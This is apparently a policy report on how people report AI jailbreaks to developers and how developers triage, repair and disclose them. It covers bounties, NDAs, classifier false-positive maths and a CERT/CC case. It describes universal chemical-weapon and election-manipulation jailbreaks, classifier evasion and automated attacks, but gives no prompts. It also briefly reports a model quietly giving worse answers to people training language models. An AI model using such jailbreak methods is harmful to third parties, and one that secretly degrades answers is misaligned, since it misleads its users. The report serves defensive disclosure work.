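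The two authors tried two of Google's feedback functions. The thumbs-down button, which has labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", produced no acknowledgment and no way to track the report. The form for reporting unlawful content carries a warning that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Both are for complaints about a particular answer and have no place to describe the method, so a person with a universal jailbreak for biological weapons could report one bad answer but not the technique for producing more.

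Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its bounties. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers' safety practices, reported in its comparison *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) that Meta limited rewards to privacy and security problems such as extracting training data. A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found the same exclusion and no concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

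The institute's grades are not much help in choosing where to report. In its summer 2026 index, the institute gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment, although only OpenAI and Anthropic pay for any jailbreaks. It gave Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, a D-.

SpaceXAI excludes "model issues" from its bounty and directs them to a safety e-mail address. In October 2025, when the company was still xAI, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He received only an automated response.

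This is one report, described by the person who sent it. Someone at the company may have read the message and acted on it without replying, but the sender couldn't distinguish that from a message nobody opened. They didn't know whether the jailbreak had been fixed, whether to report it another way or whether it was safe to discuss.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its model's risks because the documents could later help someone prove negligence. That incentive is plausible, but it seems a poor reason to ignore reports the company has already received. Even an automated reply records that the report arrived, and a warning the company ignored would probably help a plaintiff more than one it had acted on.

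### Third-party buyers

A finder can also report a jailbreak to a third party. 0DIN, the bounty program that Mozilla started, collects jailbreaks of many companies' models, including models whose developers don't pay for jailbreaks. The finder can submit them all in one place, to a buyer with no interest in making a particular model look safe.

The buyer also builds up a collection of working jailbreaks. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* describes testing each new model against everything that has worked before, and reports eleven jailbreaks for Fable 5 that predate the one that led to the US restrictions. Such a collection is useful for testing but would also be valuable to a thief. Selling a jailbreak to a third party isn't the same as reporting it to the developer, so before handing over the prompt, the finder should ask whether the buyer will tell the developer,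 how soon, who else will see it, and whether the finder may still publish.

Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher has a reason to sell a jailbreak on the black market. By that reasoning, an unpaid program for cyber jailbreaks leaves a gap, since a good jailbreak is presumably worth money to a ransomware group. The people most tempted to sell are probably not those who report through HackerOne for free.

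### The argument over NDAs

The two highest advertised rewards for jailbreaks both come with a broad NDA. OpenAI's covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may say that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreaks ("even resolved ones"), the test questions, or details of the models and classifiers.

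Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A report on a biology jailbreak contains a working prompt and the answers it produced. Publishing the prompt before a repair would give attackers the jailbreak. Even after a repair, the prompt may be a good starting point for a new jailbreak, since repairs are usually partial, and the answers stay dangerous because their instructions are still accurate. There is therefore a case for keeping both secret indefinitely. Participants also see the questions that the developer uses to test its defenses, which would show an attacker what those defenses are designed to detect.

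The agreements go much further than this. Because OpenAI's covers findings and communications, a participant can't announce that a universal jailbreak existed, how many months the company took to respond, or that the company disputed its severity. None of those facts would help anyone make a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the NDAs protect developers' reputations more than public safety. The companies' intentions are hard to know, but policymakers and the public learn about these jailbreaks only if the developer chooses to tell them.

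Unlike an ordinary embargo, an NDA with no end date removes the finder's main way to press for a fix, the prospect of publication. Software companies have also moved toward such NDAs, and the security community has criticized them for it. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why researchers would accept such a contract "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", perhaps without being paid.

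Under these NDAs, someone whose jailbreak works on several companies' models has no clear right to warn the other companies. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic encourages people to send separate reports to every affected organization and promises never to restrict them. Under its biology bounty, though, the same person would need Anthropic's express consent to disclose the jailbreak outside the program. Anthropic might well give it, but the other companies' models would stay exposed while the finder waited for an answer.

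Developers can warn each other about a jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it. Until they do, a finder who has signed an NDA has little reason to assume that the other companies know about the jailbreak.

The terms may also deter some capable people. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on Hacker News complained that participants would have to stay silent even if the company rejected their submission. One wrote that the subject was close to their interests but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". A few forum comments don't show how many researchers stayed out, and people who are happy to sign have less reason to post about it.

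Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a deadline has passed. It would also let researchers notify governments and other affected vendors. This would keep nearly all the benefits of secrecy. The hard part would be agreeing on what counts as general terms, because an expert can sometimes reconstruct a technique from a one-line description. Developers would reasonably want to see a draft first.

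For now, someone who found a jailbreak before joining a bounty should ask in writing whether the NDA will cover it once they submit it and whether they may tell other vendors, preferably getting the answer before they sign.

### Which route fits which finding

The table lists reporting routes as of late 2026. It is meant for finders who had permission to test, or who have at least considered the risk of reporting without it. A shared clearinghouse, or a tool such as FLARE-AI that sends one report to several places, could eventually replace some of these routes.

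| Finding | Where it can go | Reward | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal biology jailbreak of an OpenAI model | Bio Bounty Program, by application | Up to $50,000 | NDA on prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Universal biology jailbreak of a Claude model | Model Safety Bug Bounty, by application | Up to $35,000 | NDA, including for jailbreaks already fixed |
| The same, from someone who won't sign an NDA | Anthropic's public form | None advertised | No NDA mentioned; no promised reply |
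| Cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 | Anthropic's open program on HackerOne | None | No NDA; agree on timing before publishing; free to tell other vendors |
| Cyber jailbreak of an OpenAI model | Safety Bug Bounty, as an exception, or a private campaign if one is open | Case by case | Normally out of scope |
| Other jailbreak of a Claude model, such as one for scam e-mails | Anthropic's e-mail address for model safety | None advertised | Send enough detail to reproduce it |
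| Any jailbreak of a Google model | Feedback functions in the product | None | No acknowledgment; no place to describe the method |
| Any jailbreak of a Meta model | No concrete route; outside the bounty | None | None published for jailbreaks |
| Any jailbreak of a SpaceXAI model | Safety e-mail address; outside the bounty | None advertised | An automated reply may be the only response |
| Prompt injection that hijacks a user's OpenAI agent | Safety Bug Bounty | Paid | Must work at least half the time |
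| Security flaw in OpenAI's software | Security Bug Bounty | Up to $172,000 with bonuses | Responsible disclosure |
| Jailbreak that works on several companies' models | A separate report to each company | Depends on the company | Get written consent to warn the others before signing any NDA |

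## What developers do with a reported jailbreak

Suppose the freelance programmer in Leeds got permission, found that a reworded request does produce convincing scam e-mails, and reported it. The company then has to decide whether the problem is worth repairing, how many harmless requests a repair may disrupt, and what kind of repair to try, since there is no faulty line of code to correct. Developers publish little about this work. One of the more detailed accounts is about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic repaired in June 2026 while a government export-control order kept the model off the market.

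### From the inbox to a severity rating

A serious jailbreak report may arrive at any hour. After the events of June, Anthropic began setting up a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock. Whoever is on duty checks that the report names the model and version and includes the whole conversation, and asks the reporter for anything missing. They should also limit who can open the report, since it may contain a working prompt and dangerous output.

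An engineer then tries to reproduce the result many times on the same version of the model, because a single refusal proves little. If the programmer's prompt yields a usable scam e-mail in 14 of 20 attempts, the company has a 70% success rate to compare with later results. The engineer also needs to try rewordings, other subjects and the company's other models, because a fix based only on the reported prompt will probably block only that prompt. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that the US government run a similar process, reproducing each attack and its variants and testing them on many companies' models.

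Running the prompt with each safeguard switched off in turn helps developers find what failed. The model may have failed to decline the request, the classifier may have missed it, or both, and each failure needs a different fix.

The developer then uses the severity rating to decide how quickly to respond. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Those measures would presumably be crude, perhaps blocking a whole topic until engineers have something better. A jailbreak that produces scam e-mails would go into a queue.

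### Choosing a remedy

Retraining the model comes closest to fixing the cause. The developer adds examples of the attack, paired with refusals, to the training data, and the model may learn to decline reworded versions too. But retraining is slow, and the developer must then retest the whole model, because a model that has learned to refuse scam e-mails may also refuse to help a bank warn its customers about them. Retraining also doesn't remove the underlying weakness. Researchers described that weakness in neural networks in 2013, and after a decade of work nobody knew how to build a model without it, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*. Anthropic therefore built a barrier around its models instead of trying to fix them.

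Developers can try to block a reported jailbreak with a classifier, a smaller system that screens requests to the model. Engineers collect examples of the attack, generate variations, add harmless requests that resemble it, and train the classifier to tell them apart. This is an attractive quick fix because it doesn't require changing the model. But a classifier has to use little enough compute to run on every request, so it is usually less capable than the model it protects. Quanta Magazine describes research led by Jaiden Fairoze at Berkeley in which the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok let through requests that the models could interpret but the filters couldn't. A more capable classifier would narrow that gap but use more compute.

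A developer can change the system instructions, the text it puts in front of every conversation, in minutes and undo the change just as quickly. However, the change affects only products that use those instructions, and a business that builds its own chatbot on the model normally writes its own. Many jailbreaks already work despite instructions that forbid the requested output, so adding another such instruction may not help for long.

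A developer can also monitor accounts and suspend those that show a pattern of misuse. This is most promising against automated attacks. As CNAS explains, the technique that UK AISI introduced in February 2026 refines a jailbreak using only the responses that an outsider can see, which takes a great many attempts. An account that triggers thousands of blocks in an afternoon is much easier to notice than a patient human attacker. Experts quoted in The New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) point out that companies must track an enormous volume of activity around the world and are wary of barring legitimate users. Someone who loses an account can also turn to an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the newspaper that this is something "you can just do [...] from your phone".

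Monitoring depends on records: a developer that deletes conversations immediately can't find out after a report whether anyone else had used the same jailbreak, or for how long. Keeping data longer doesn't block jailbreaks by itself, and it is a drawback for customers such as hospitals and law firms, who may have chosen a service because it stores nothing. A developer could compromise by keeping only the conversations that a classifier flagged, but this would miss the most useful records, because a successful jailbreak is often one that the classifier didn't flag.

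Developers can't always tell from a request's wording whether the user is an attacker, because a professional hired to break into a client's network asks for the same things as a criminal. Anthropic expects to block such work in Fable 5 "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors", and it gave the less restricted Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners. Restricting a capability to vetted users works as long as the vetting is reliable, but criminals can steal a vetted account. It also shuts out competent defenders the company doesn't know.

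Developers usually combine several of these measures. When Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could choose from retraining, filtering and restricted access, according to ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025). Makers of open-weight models have far fewer options. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that developers can patch jailbreaks of closed models as people discover them, but have very little control over how people use open ones.

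CNAS also suggests protecting whatever the jailbreak threatens, without changing the model. If a jailbroken model finds a security flaw in a popular program, fixing the flaw also prevents attackers who use other models from exploiting it.

Finally, the company can accept the risk. Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from extracting Claude's system instructions, for example, because it publishes them itself. A more debatable case came soon after Fable 5's launch, when the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what Pliny called a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the method relied on a long-standing limitation of nearly all language models. The company said a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or a sophisticated cyberattack.

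That definition is narrower than Anthropic's usual one, which covers any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. The company may well have been right to have its engineers work on other things. But it is more useful to tell someone who reports a jailbreak that the company knows about the problem and has decided not to fix it than to tell them it isn't a jailbreak.

### The safety margin

A classifier in effect estimates how dangerous a request looks, and the developer sets the threshold for blocking it. Anthropic sets this threshold cautiously, so the classifier also blocks requests that are probably harmless. These requests make up the safety margin. Minor jailbreaks unblock only requests within this margin, which limits the damage they can do.

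For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, and users noticed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* said the filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example.

Anthropic sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. At launch, it quietly gave worse answers to people who wanted help training advanced language models, but it dropped that practice within days after an angry reaction. Software that sends a blocked request now receives a machine-readable code, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Attackers can learn from being told about every block, but telling users still seems the better policy, because a programmer who doesn't know that a classifier has intervened may trust a poor answer.

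The size of the margin can change. In August 2026, Anthropic updated the biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests than it did at launch, as *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains. The classifier still has a margin and blocks some content that is very likely harmless.

### When nearly every alarm is false

A classifier can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it blocks a request. In a hypothetical example, 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore blocks 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

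| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the blocked requests is malicious, even though the classifier blocks 99% of malicious requests and only 1% of harmless ones. This is because harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to one.

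In general, if b is the share of requests that are malicious, t the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, then the share of blocks that are correct is

tb / (tb + f(1 − b)).

For half of the blocks to be correct, the share of harmless requests that are blocked (f) would have to be about tb / (1 − b), or one in 10,000, where t is the share of harmful requests that are blocked and b is the share of all requests that are harmful. Raising t from 99% to 100% barely changes the result.

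A larger safety margin also flags more harmless requests. Suppose the developer moves the boundary so that the classifier catches 99.9% of malicious requests and flags 3% of harmless ones. For every million requests, it now catches about one more malicious request than before and flags about 20,000 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile if the malicious request could help someone make a pathogen, but it would make no sense for scam e-mails, which a criminal can write without help. Even the stricter setting doesn't stop an attacker who keeps trying.

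A company also shouldn't suspend an account because of a single flag. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker who sends only malicious requests. Before any flags, the odds are 9,999 to 1 that an account is harmless. A flag is 99 times as likely for a malicious request as for a harmless one, so each flag multiplies the odds that the account is malicious by 99. If an account's first request is flagged, the odds are still about 101 to 1 that the account is harmless. If the first two requests are flagged, the odds are roughly even, and if the first three are flagged, the odds are about 97 to 1 that the account is malicious.

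This calculation assumes that a harmless user's flags are independent, which they aren't in practice. A virologist or a security engineer who triggers a classifier once will probably keep triggering it all day, because all of their work resembles what it was trained to catch. An automatic rule that suspends people after three flags would therefore remove many of the experts whom the developer most wants to keep, so someone has to read the conversations before the developer suspends anyone.

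### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's best-known research on filters that block jailbreaks is a method called Constitutional Classifiers. Researchers describe in ordinary language which content is forbidden and which similar content is harmless. A language model generates many examples of both kinds, and the researchers use them to train classifiers that check requests and answers. When somebody reports a new kind of jailbreak, the researchers can add examples in that style and retrain the classifiers.

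In its 2025 paper on the method, Anthropic estimated that outside testers had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version blocked about 95% of a set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, while increasing refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. VentureBeat used the 95% figure in its headline, *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*.

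Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system. The test had eight levels, all about chemical weapons, and the challenge was to beat every level with a single "universal" jailbreak. Nobody had managed this when VentureBeat reported on the launch, although a bug in the interface had let some people advance without jailbreaking anything. By the time the test closed in February 2025, four participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The earlier 3,000 hours of red teaming predicted this result poorly, probably in part because the public was attacking a system that refused less often than the earlier one.

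A successor followed in January 2026. CNAS reports that testers made 198,000 attempts on it in over 1,700 hours and found some narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. Anthropic reported that it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and increased computing by about 1%.

Much of the reduction in computing comes from checking in two stages. A classifier that needs little computing checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. Because malicious requests are so rare, running the second classifier on every request would use nearly all of its computing on harmless conversations. The first classifier can also flag exchanges more readily, since a flag at that stage leads only to a closer check. If the classifier in the illustration wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless requests instead of 1%, it would block about 500 of them, and roughly one block in six would be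 correct.

This greatly reduced the cost, and the clean record was encouraging, though it came from a limited number of people over a limited time. A month later, UK AISI published its automated technique. CNAS thinks this made jailbreaks easier to find from then on, and that developers often have to block more harmless requests to keep up.

### The classifier added to Fable 5

The report that led to the June 2026 repair described a way to get Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts with that technique. The company says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

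Anthropic said that the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, but it didn't say how much more often, so outsiders can't weigh this drawback against the benefit. The 99% figure also applies to only one technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier works against methods its designers haven't seen.

If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could do the same, the repair hardly hindered attackers, though it gave some programmers worse answers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a stronger version of the objection, which is that the prompts worked because they were ordinary requests from a defender, and that no one can remove the capability "without making the model worse at fixing bugs and verifying patches".

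The objection is persuasive about this jailbreak, but less so about classifiers in general. A developer can accept a weaker debugging assistant for a while if the alternative is releasing a model that writes working attacks. In this case, however, Anthropic needed to get its model back on the market, and a visible fix helped. The severity of the finding doesn't seem to explain the repair.

### How a repair fails

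The most common worry is that a fix will block the reported wording but not the method behind it. If engineers train a classifier on a hundred versions of the reported prompt and test it on the same hundred, it will score very well, but they will learn little about whether it catches new versions. They need to test it on versions it wasn't trained on, preferably written by someone who didn't build it. Before release, they could also measure how often it blocks legitimate text, such as a bank's warnings about fraud.

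A good classifier protects a model only where it is running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms used by its contractors (Loupia, 2026, *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*). Those platforms weren't open to the public, so the lapse was less serious than it would have been in a consumer product, but it still lasted most of a year at a company that puts unusual effort into these filters. Developers should therefore run the final retest on the website, app or programming interface that customers use, not on a laboratory copy.

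Older models can also be a weak point. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how the publication *Transformer* jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6 in a long conversation. The model produced an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting, with 135 invented personas and 3,000 further accounts to flood comment sections. Anthropic had released several newer models by the time the article appeared in October 2026. The test doesn't show whether those models would have produced the same plan, but fixing the latest model doesn't protect customers who still use an earlier one, or stop attackers from using it.

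A repaired flaw can also return in a later model. Each new model goes through its own training, so an earlier fix may not carry over unless the developer includes the old examples in that training and runs the old attacks again. Software engineers call this kind of retesting regression testing. It takes little effort because the developer already has the prompts.

### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

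A recent complaint suggests that Anthropic may have skipped this step at least once. AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) summarizes a July 2026 IEEE Spectrum article in which the researcher Dave Kuszmar described seven jailbreaks that worked on nearly all major models. Two of the seven worked on Claude. Kuszmar reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before the company's stock market launch, he retried one of them, called Inception, and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report of December 5, gives this account and adds that, according to Kuszmar, the company did not answer his messages.

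The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) had publicly described Inception in April 2025, about a year and a half before the retest, and Claude was among the affected services. A good-faith fix might have missed reworded prompts, but it should have stopped identical ones. Kuszmar fairly complains that even a simple list of banned text would have caught them.

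The evidence is one researcher's account, reported second-hand, and it doesn't establish what went wrong. Anthropic may have fixed one model and then released another without testing the old prompts on it. It may have deployed the fix in only some of its products. Or "resolved" may have meant only that somebody closed the ticket, perhaps after deciding that the output fell outside the areas its strongest classifiers protect. Each explanation would call for a different correction, and someone who reports a jailbreak can't tell from the word "resolved" which one applies.

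### Counting old jailbreaks on new models

0DIN tested its catalog of old jailbreaks on successive Claude models. It found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 (30% fewer) and 11 on Fable 5 (88% fewer than on Opus 4.8). The count should not have fallen like this if Anthropic's repairs routinely disappeared with each new model.

The figure of 11 is a minimum, because the suspension of Fable 5 cut the testing short. 0DIN doesn't say how much of the catalog it had tested by then, so the interruption may explain some of the drop. The counts also weight every jailbreak equally, although one that extracts song lyrics matters less than one that extracts instructions for a weapon. Part of the improvement presumably comes from Fable 5's unusually large safety margin rather than better knowledge of old attacks.

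0DIN buys jailbreaks and sells testing tools, so it profits when companies believe their models are vulnerable. Its warning that the number is bound to rise therefore calls for caution. There is less reason to doubt the downward trend, which 0DIN credits to Anthropic, because it isn't especially good for 0DIN's business.

Kuszmar's complaint and 0DIN's counts can both be accurate, because a developer can block most of a catalog and still miss a particular jailbreak that it has promised to fix. It is unclear whether Anthropic knew about the 11 jailbreaks that still worked. If it knew, it had either failed to fix them or accepted the risk. Otherwise, reports were not getting from the people who find jailbreaks to the people who can fix them.

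### Answering the reporter

The company should eventually reply to the programmer in Leeds. A useful reply would include the severity rating and the reason for it, the models and products the company has changed, and the success rate before and after. For example, "Your prompt worked in 14 of 20 attempts on the old version and in none of 200 on the new one" is a claim she can check. If the company has decided to accept the risk, it should tell her that too, since she may want to dispute the decision or warn others.

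The company could also ask the person who reported the jailbreak to try it again after the repair, and extend her permission to do so. She already knows the method and has a better motive than most employees to find out whether the repair works.

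## What to publish, when, and whom to tell first

The programmer in Leeds has reported her jailbreak to the company. She now has to decide whether to publish anything, how much detail to give, how long to wait, and whether to tell other companies with the same weakness first. She can correct most mistakes later, but she can't take back a prompt once it is online.

### Whether to publish

People who depend on a model can't judge the risk if only its developer knows how it fails. A school choosing a chatbot, or a government deciding whether to regulate one, mostly has to rely on the developer's own account. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considers whether publicizing a flaw in a model's behavior, such as manipulation or hate speech, would help consumers pick safer products without meaningfully helping malicious actors.

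The prospect of publication also gives developers a reason to act, and researchers who give it up may get little in return. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one team's attempts to report a jailbreak. On May 20, 2026, the team sent OpenAI a report through a form, and it gave the company's support staff the transcript of a successful attack on GPT-5.5. The staff thanked the researchers and passed the findings on. The team also wrote to individual safety researchers whose addresses it found on Anthropic's papers, and one answered. Anthropic does have an e-mail address for jailbreak reports, so either the team never found it or writing to it didn't help. The researchers said they were holding their findings back "for now" to give the companies time, but a company loses nothing by being slow if there is no set publication date.

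A published jailbreak also helps other defenders. A rival developer can try it on its own models, and a bank that has built a chatbot on someone else's model can add its own filter.

The main argument against publishing is that attackers can copy a jailbreak immediately, and some are looking for one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. The developer may never fully fix the weakness, especially in an open-weight model, and third parties would suffer the harm.

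People who argue for and against publishing jailbreaks are mostly talking about different information. A school or a government needs to know that the model fails, how often, and how the company responded, while an attacker needs the prompt. So how much to publish matters more than whether to publish.

### Four levels of detail

The table separates four things that a finder could make public. Its last column is a suggestion, since researchers have no agreed rule.

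| Level of detail | What readers learn | What an attacker gains | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | That a jailbreak worked on a named model, how often, and what the developer did | The knowledge that searching will pay off | Within weeks of the report |
| General class | Which broad family of techniques it belongs to | A place to start looking | After every affected developer has had time to respond, or at once if the link is already public |
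| Method | How the technique works, in enough detail for a specialist to rebuild it | Most of the work | After a retest shows that the repair holds |
| Full prompt and outputs | The exact text and the model's answers | A working attack, and whatever the answers teach | The prompt, once it no longer works on any model that matters; dangerous answers, never |

Announcing that a jailbreak exists carries the least risk, and it is closest to what Project Zero now does within about a week of reporting a software flaw. It still carries some risk, because someone who knows that a universal jailbreak exists may search longer before giving up.

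Naming a general class of jailbreak is usually safe when the class is well known, but researchers can use that as an excuse for not reporting what they found. For *ADVERSA* (2026), a researcher jailbroke models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and published the general categories that worked, but withheld the exact prompts, reasoning that they could help attackers. The researcher told none of the three companies beforehand because, by the researcher's account, the categories were already in the literature and no new technical flaw was involved. But if the prompts could help attackers, they could have helped the companies too, and sending them in a private e-mail would have taken little effort.

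Class and method are the hardest to tell apart. One rough check is to show the draft to a skilled colleague who has never seen the prompt. If the colleague can say how to reconstruct the prompt, the draft describes the method, even if its author didn't intend it to.

There are few good reasons to publish a full prompt that still works. Even Pliny the Liberator withheld a jailbreak in July 2026. Researchers who need the prompt to check a result can ask for it privately, as *ADVERSA* invites them to do. Whether to publish the model's answers is a separate decision, because some answers, such as a scam e-mail from an invented bank, are harmless to print, while others, such as directions for a chemical weapon, are not.

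A finder may want to withhold some attack prompts even from the developer. Transluce gives developers representative examples but may hold back other prompts so that it can later test whether a fix works on ones the engineers haven't seen. This is sensible as long as the developer gets enough examples to understand the problem.

### How long to wait

Disclosure deadlines for software flaws are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces shorter deadlines for flaws that the company finds in other people's software and reports on or after January 1, 2027. Vendors and volunteer maintainers will get 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, instead of 90. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is available,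 Anthropic will wait 30 days before sharing full technical details, down from 45. The limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting stays at seven days.

Anthropic's main reason for a shorter wait is rediscovery. A 90-day wait made sense when a flaw was likely to stay private for months, but the company now sees different people finding the same flaws more often, because other AI models are increasingly likely to find a flaw that one model can find. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance each month that somebody else finds a given flaw. The chance within three months is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If better tools raise the monthly chance to 30%, the three-month chance rises to about 66%, but a one-month deadline keeps it at 30%, close to the original 27%.

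OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* sets no strict timeline for publishing the flaws that OpenAI finds in others' software. It lists circumstances in which the company may publish, such as when the vendor gives permission or attackers are already using the flaw.

Part of the reasoning behind a fixed deadline applies to jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are at least as likely as software flaws to be rediscovered, since hobbyists, criminals and automated tools are all trying to break the same few chatbots. After a software patch comes out, millions of people may still have to install it, which is why Anthropic waits another 30 days, but the developer of a hosted model can protect every user at once by changing its own servers.

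The deadline works poorly for jailbreaks because, if it expires before the jailbreak is repaired, the finder would be publishing a working attack. Anthropic makes exceptions for software that is slow to repair, agreeing on a timetable with the vendor when a flaw is in critical infrastructure or needs a change to a technical standard. The same exception for jailbreaks would cover a large share of cases.

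A workable compromise is to keep the disclosure deadline but publish less when it arrives. The finder would disclose that the jailbreak exists, its general class, its success rate and what the developer did about it, but would keep the prompt private until a retest showed it no longer worked. This puts less pressure on a developer than a software disclosure deadline does, because a company can ignore a vague announcement more easily than a public exploit. The pressure may still be enough to make a company act if it sells its models to banks and hospitals.

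Transluce already does something close to this. It counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, tells the affected developer first, and generally publishes within 60 days unless both sides agree to wait and the developer is making a good-faith effort. It may leave out details that would mainly help attackers, especially for open-weight models that nobody can patch. Its definition of a security vulnerability is awkward, though, because it requires a specific, feasible technical fix, and it isn't obvious that most universal jailbreaks have one.

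Transluce may also give no advance notice to a developer that offers researchers no safe harbor or has a record of retaliating against them. This protects its staff and gives developers a reason to treat testers better. But if Transluce applied the exception to a serious jailbreak, the harm would fall on third parties who had no say in the developer's policy.

The programmer in Leeds could give the company 60 days before publishing the general class of jailbreak, its 14 successes in 20 attempts and the company's reply. This would do little harm, because criminals can already write scam e-mails without her prompt. Including the prompt would add little benefit. If she has reason to think that other chatbots have the same weakness, she should tell their developers when she first tells the company.

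### Eight services and one public note

In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) handled a case of this kind. Its vulnerability note VU#667211 covers two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost identical wording. Dave Kuszmar reported one, called Inception, and later found that it still worked on Claude. Jacob Liddle reported the other. According to CERT/CC, Inception affected eight services, and Liddle's jailbreak affected all of them except Meta's.

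CERT/CC published the note on April 25, 2025. Its entries for the vendors give the following dates and responses:

| Vendor | Told on | Days until publication | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 6 | 50 | None |
| Google | March 6 | 50 | None |
| Mistral AI | March 6 | 50 | None |
| OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | A "traditional jailbreak", not an architectural flaw |
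| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X (for Grok) | April 8 | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | No entry | – | No entry, although its Copilot is among the affected services |

In a reply dated March 27, DeepSeek responded to a claim that the jailbreak had exposed the model's internal parameters and system instructions. The company said the model had made these up, thanked the reporter, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception in the vendor entry but as affected in the main text. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek accepted that the jailbreak worked but denied that it was a vulnerability.

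CERT/CC also wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. The entries contain only DeepSeek's statement and don't identify any company that made a change. Vendors may have replied privately, but someone who used one of these chatbots in May 2025 couldn't tell from the note whether the chatbot was still vulnerable, which is normally the most useful information in a software advisory.

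In the terms of the table above, CERT/CC published the existence of both jailbreaks, their general class and a few sentences on the method. It listed the kinds of content they unblocked, including weapons, drugs, phishing e-mails and malware, but published no prompts or outputs. An experienced jailbreaker could perhaps have rebuilt the jailbreaks from the description. CERT/CC rated them as low in severity on their own, but considered the risk higher because so many systems shared the weakness. This seems a reasonable amount to publish about low-severity jailbreaks. Publishing as much about the method would be harder to defend if a jailbreak reliably produced instructions for making a pathogen.

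The process let one organization warn seven companies and inform the public within two months, even though six of the companies stayed silent. But X had 17 days to respond while OpenAI had 50, and the note gives no success rates or model versions, so nobody can use it to measure how well a fix works.

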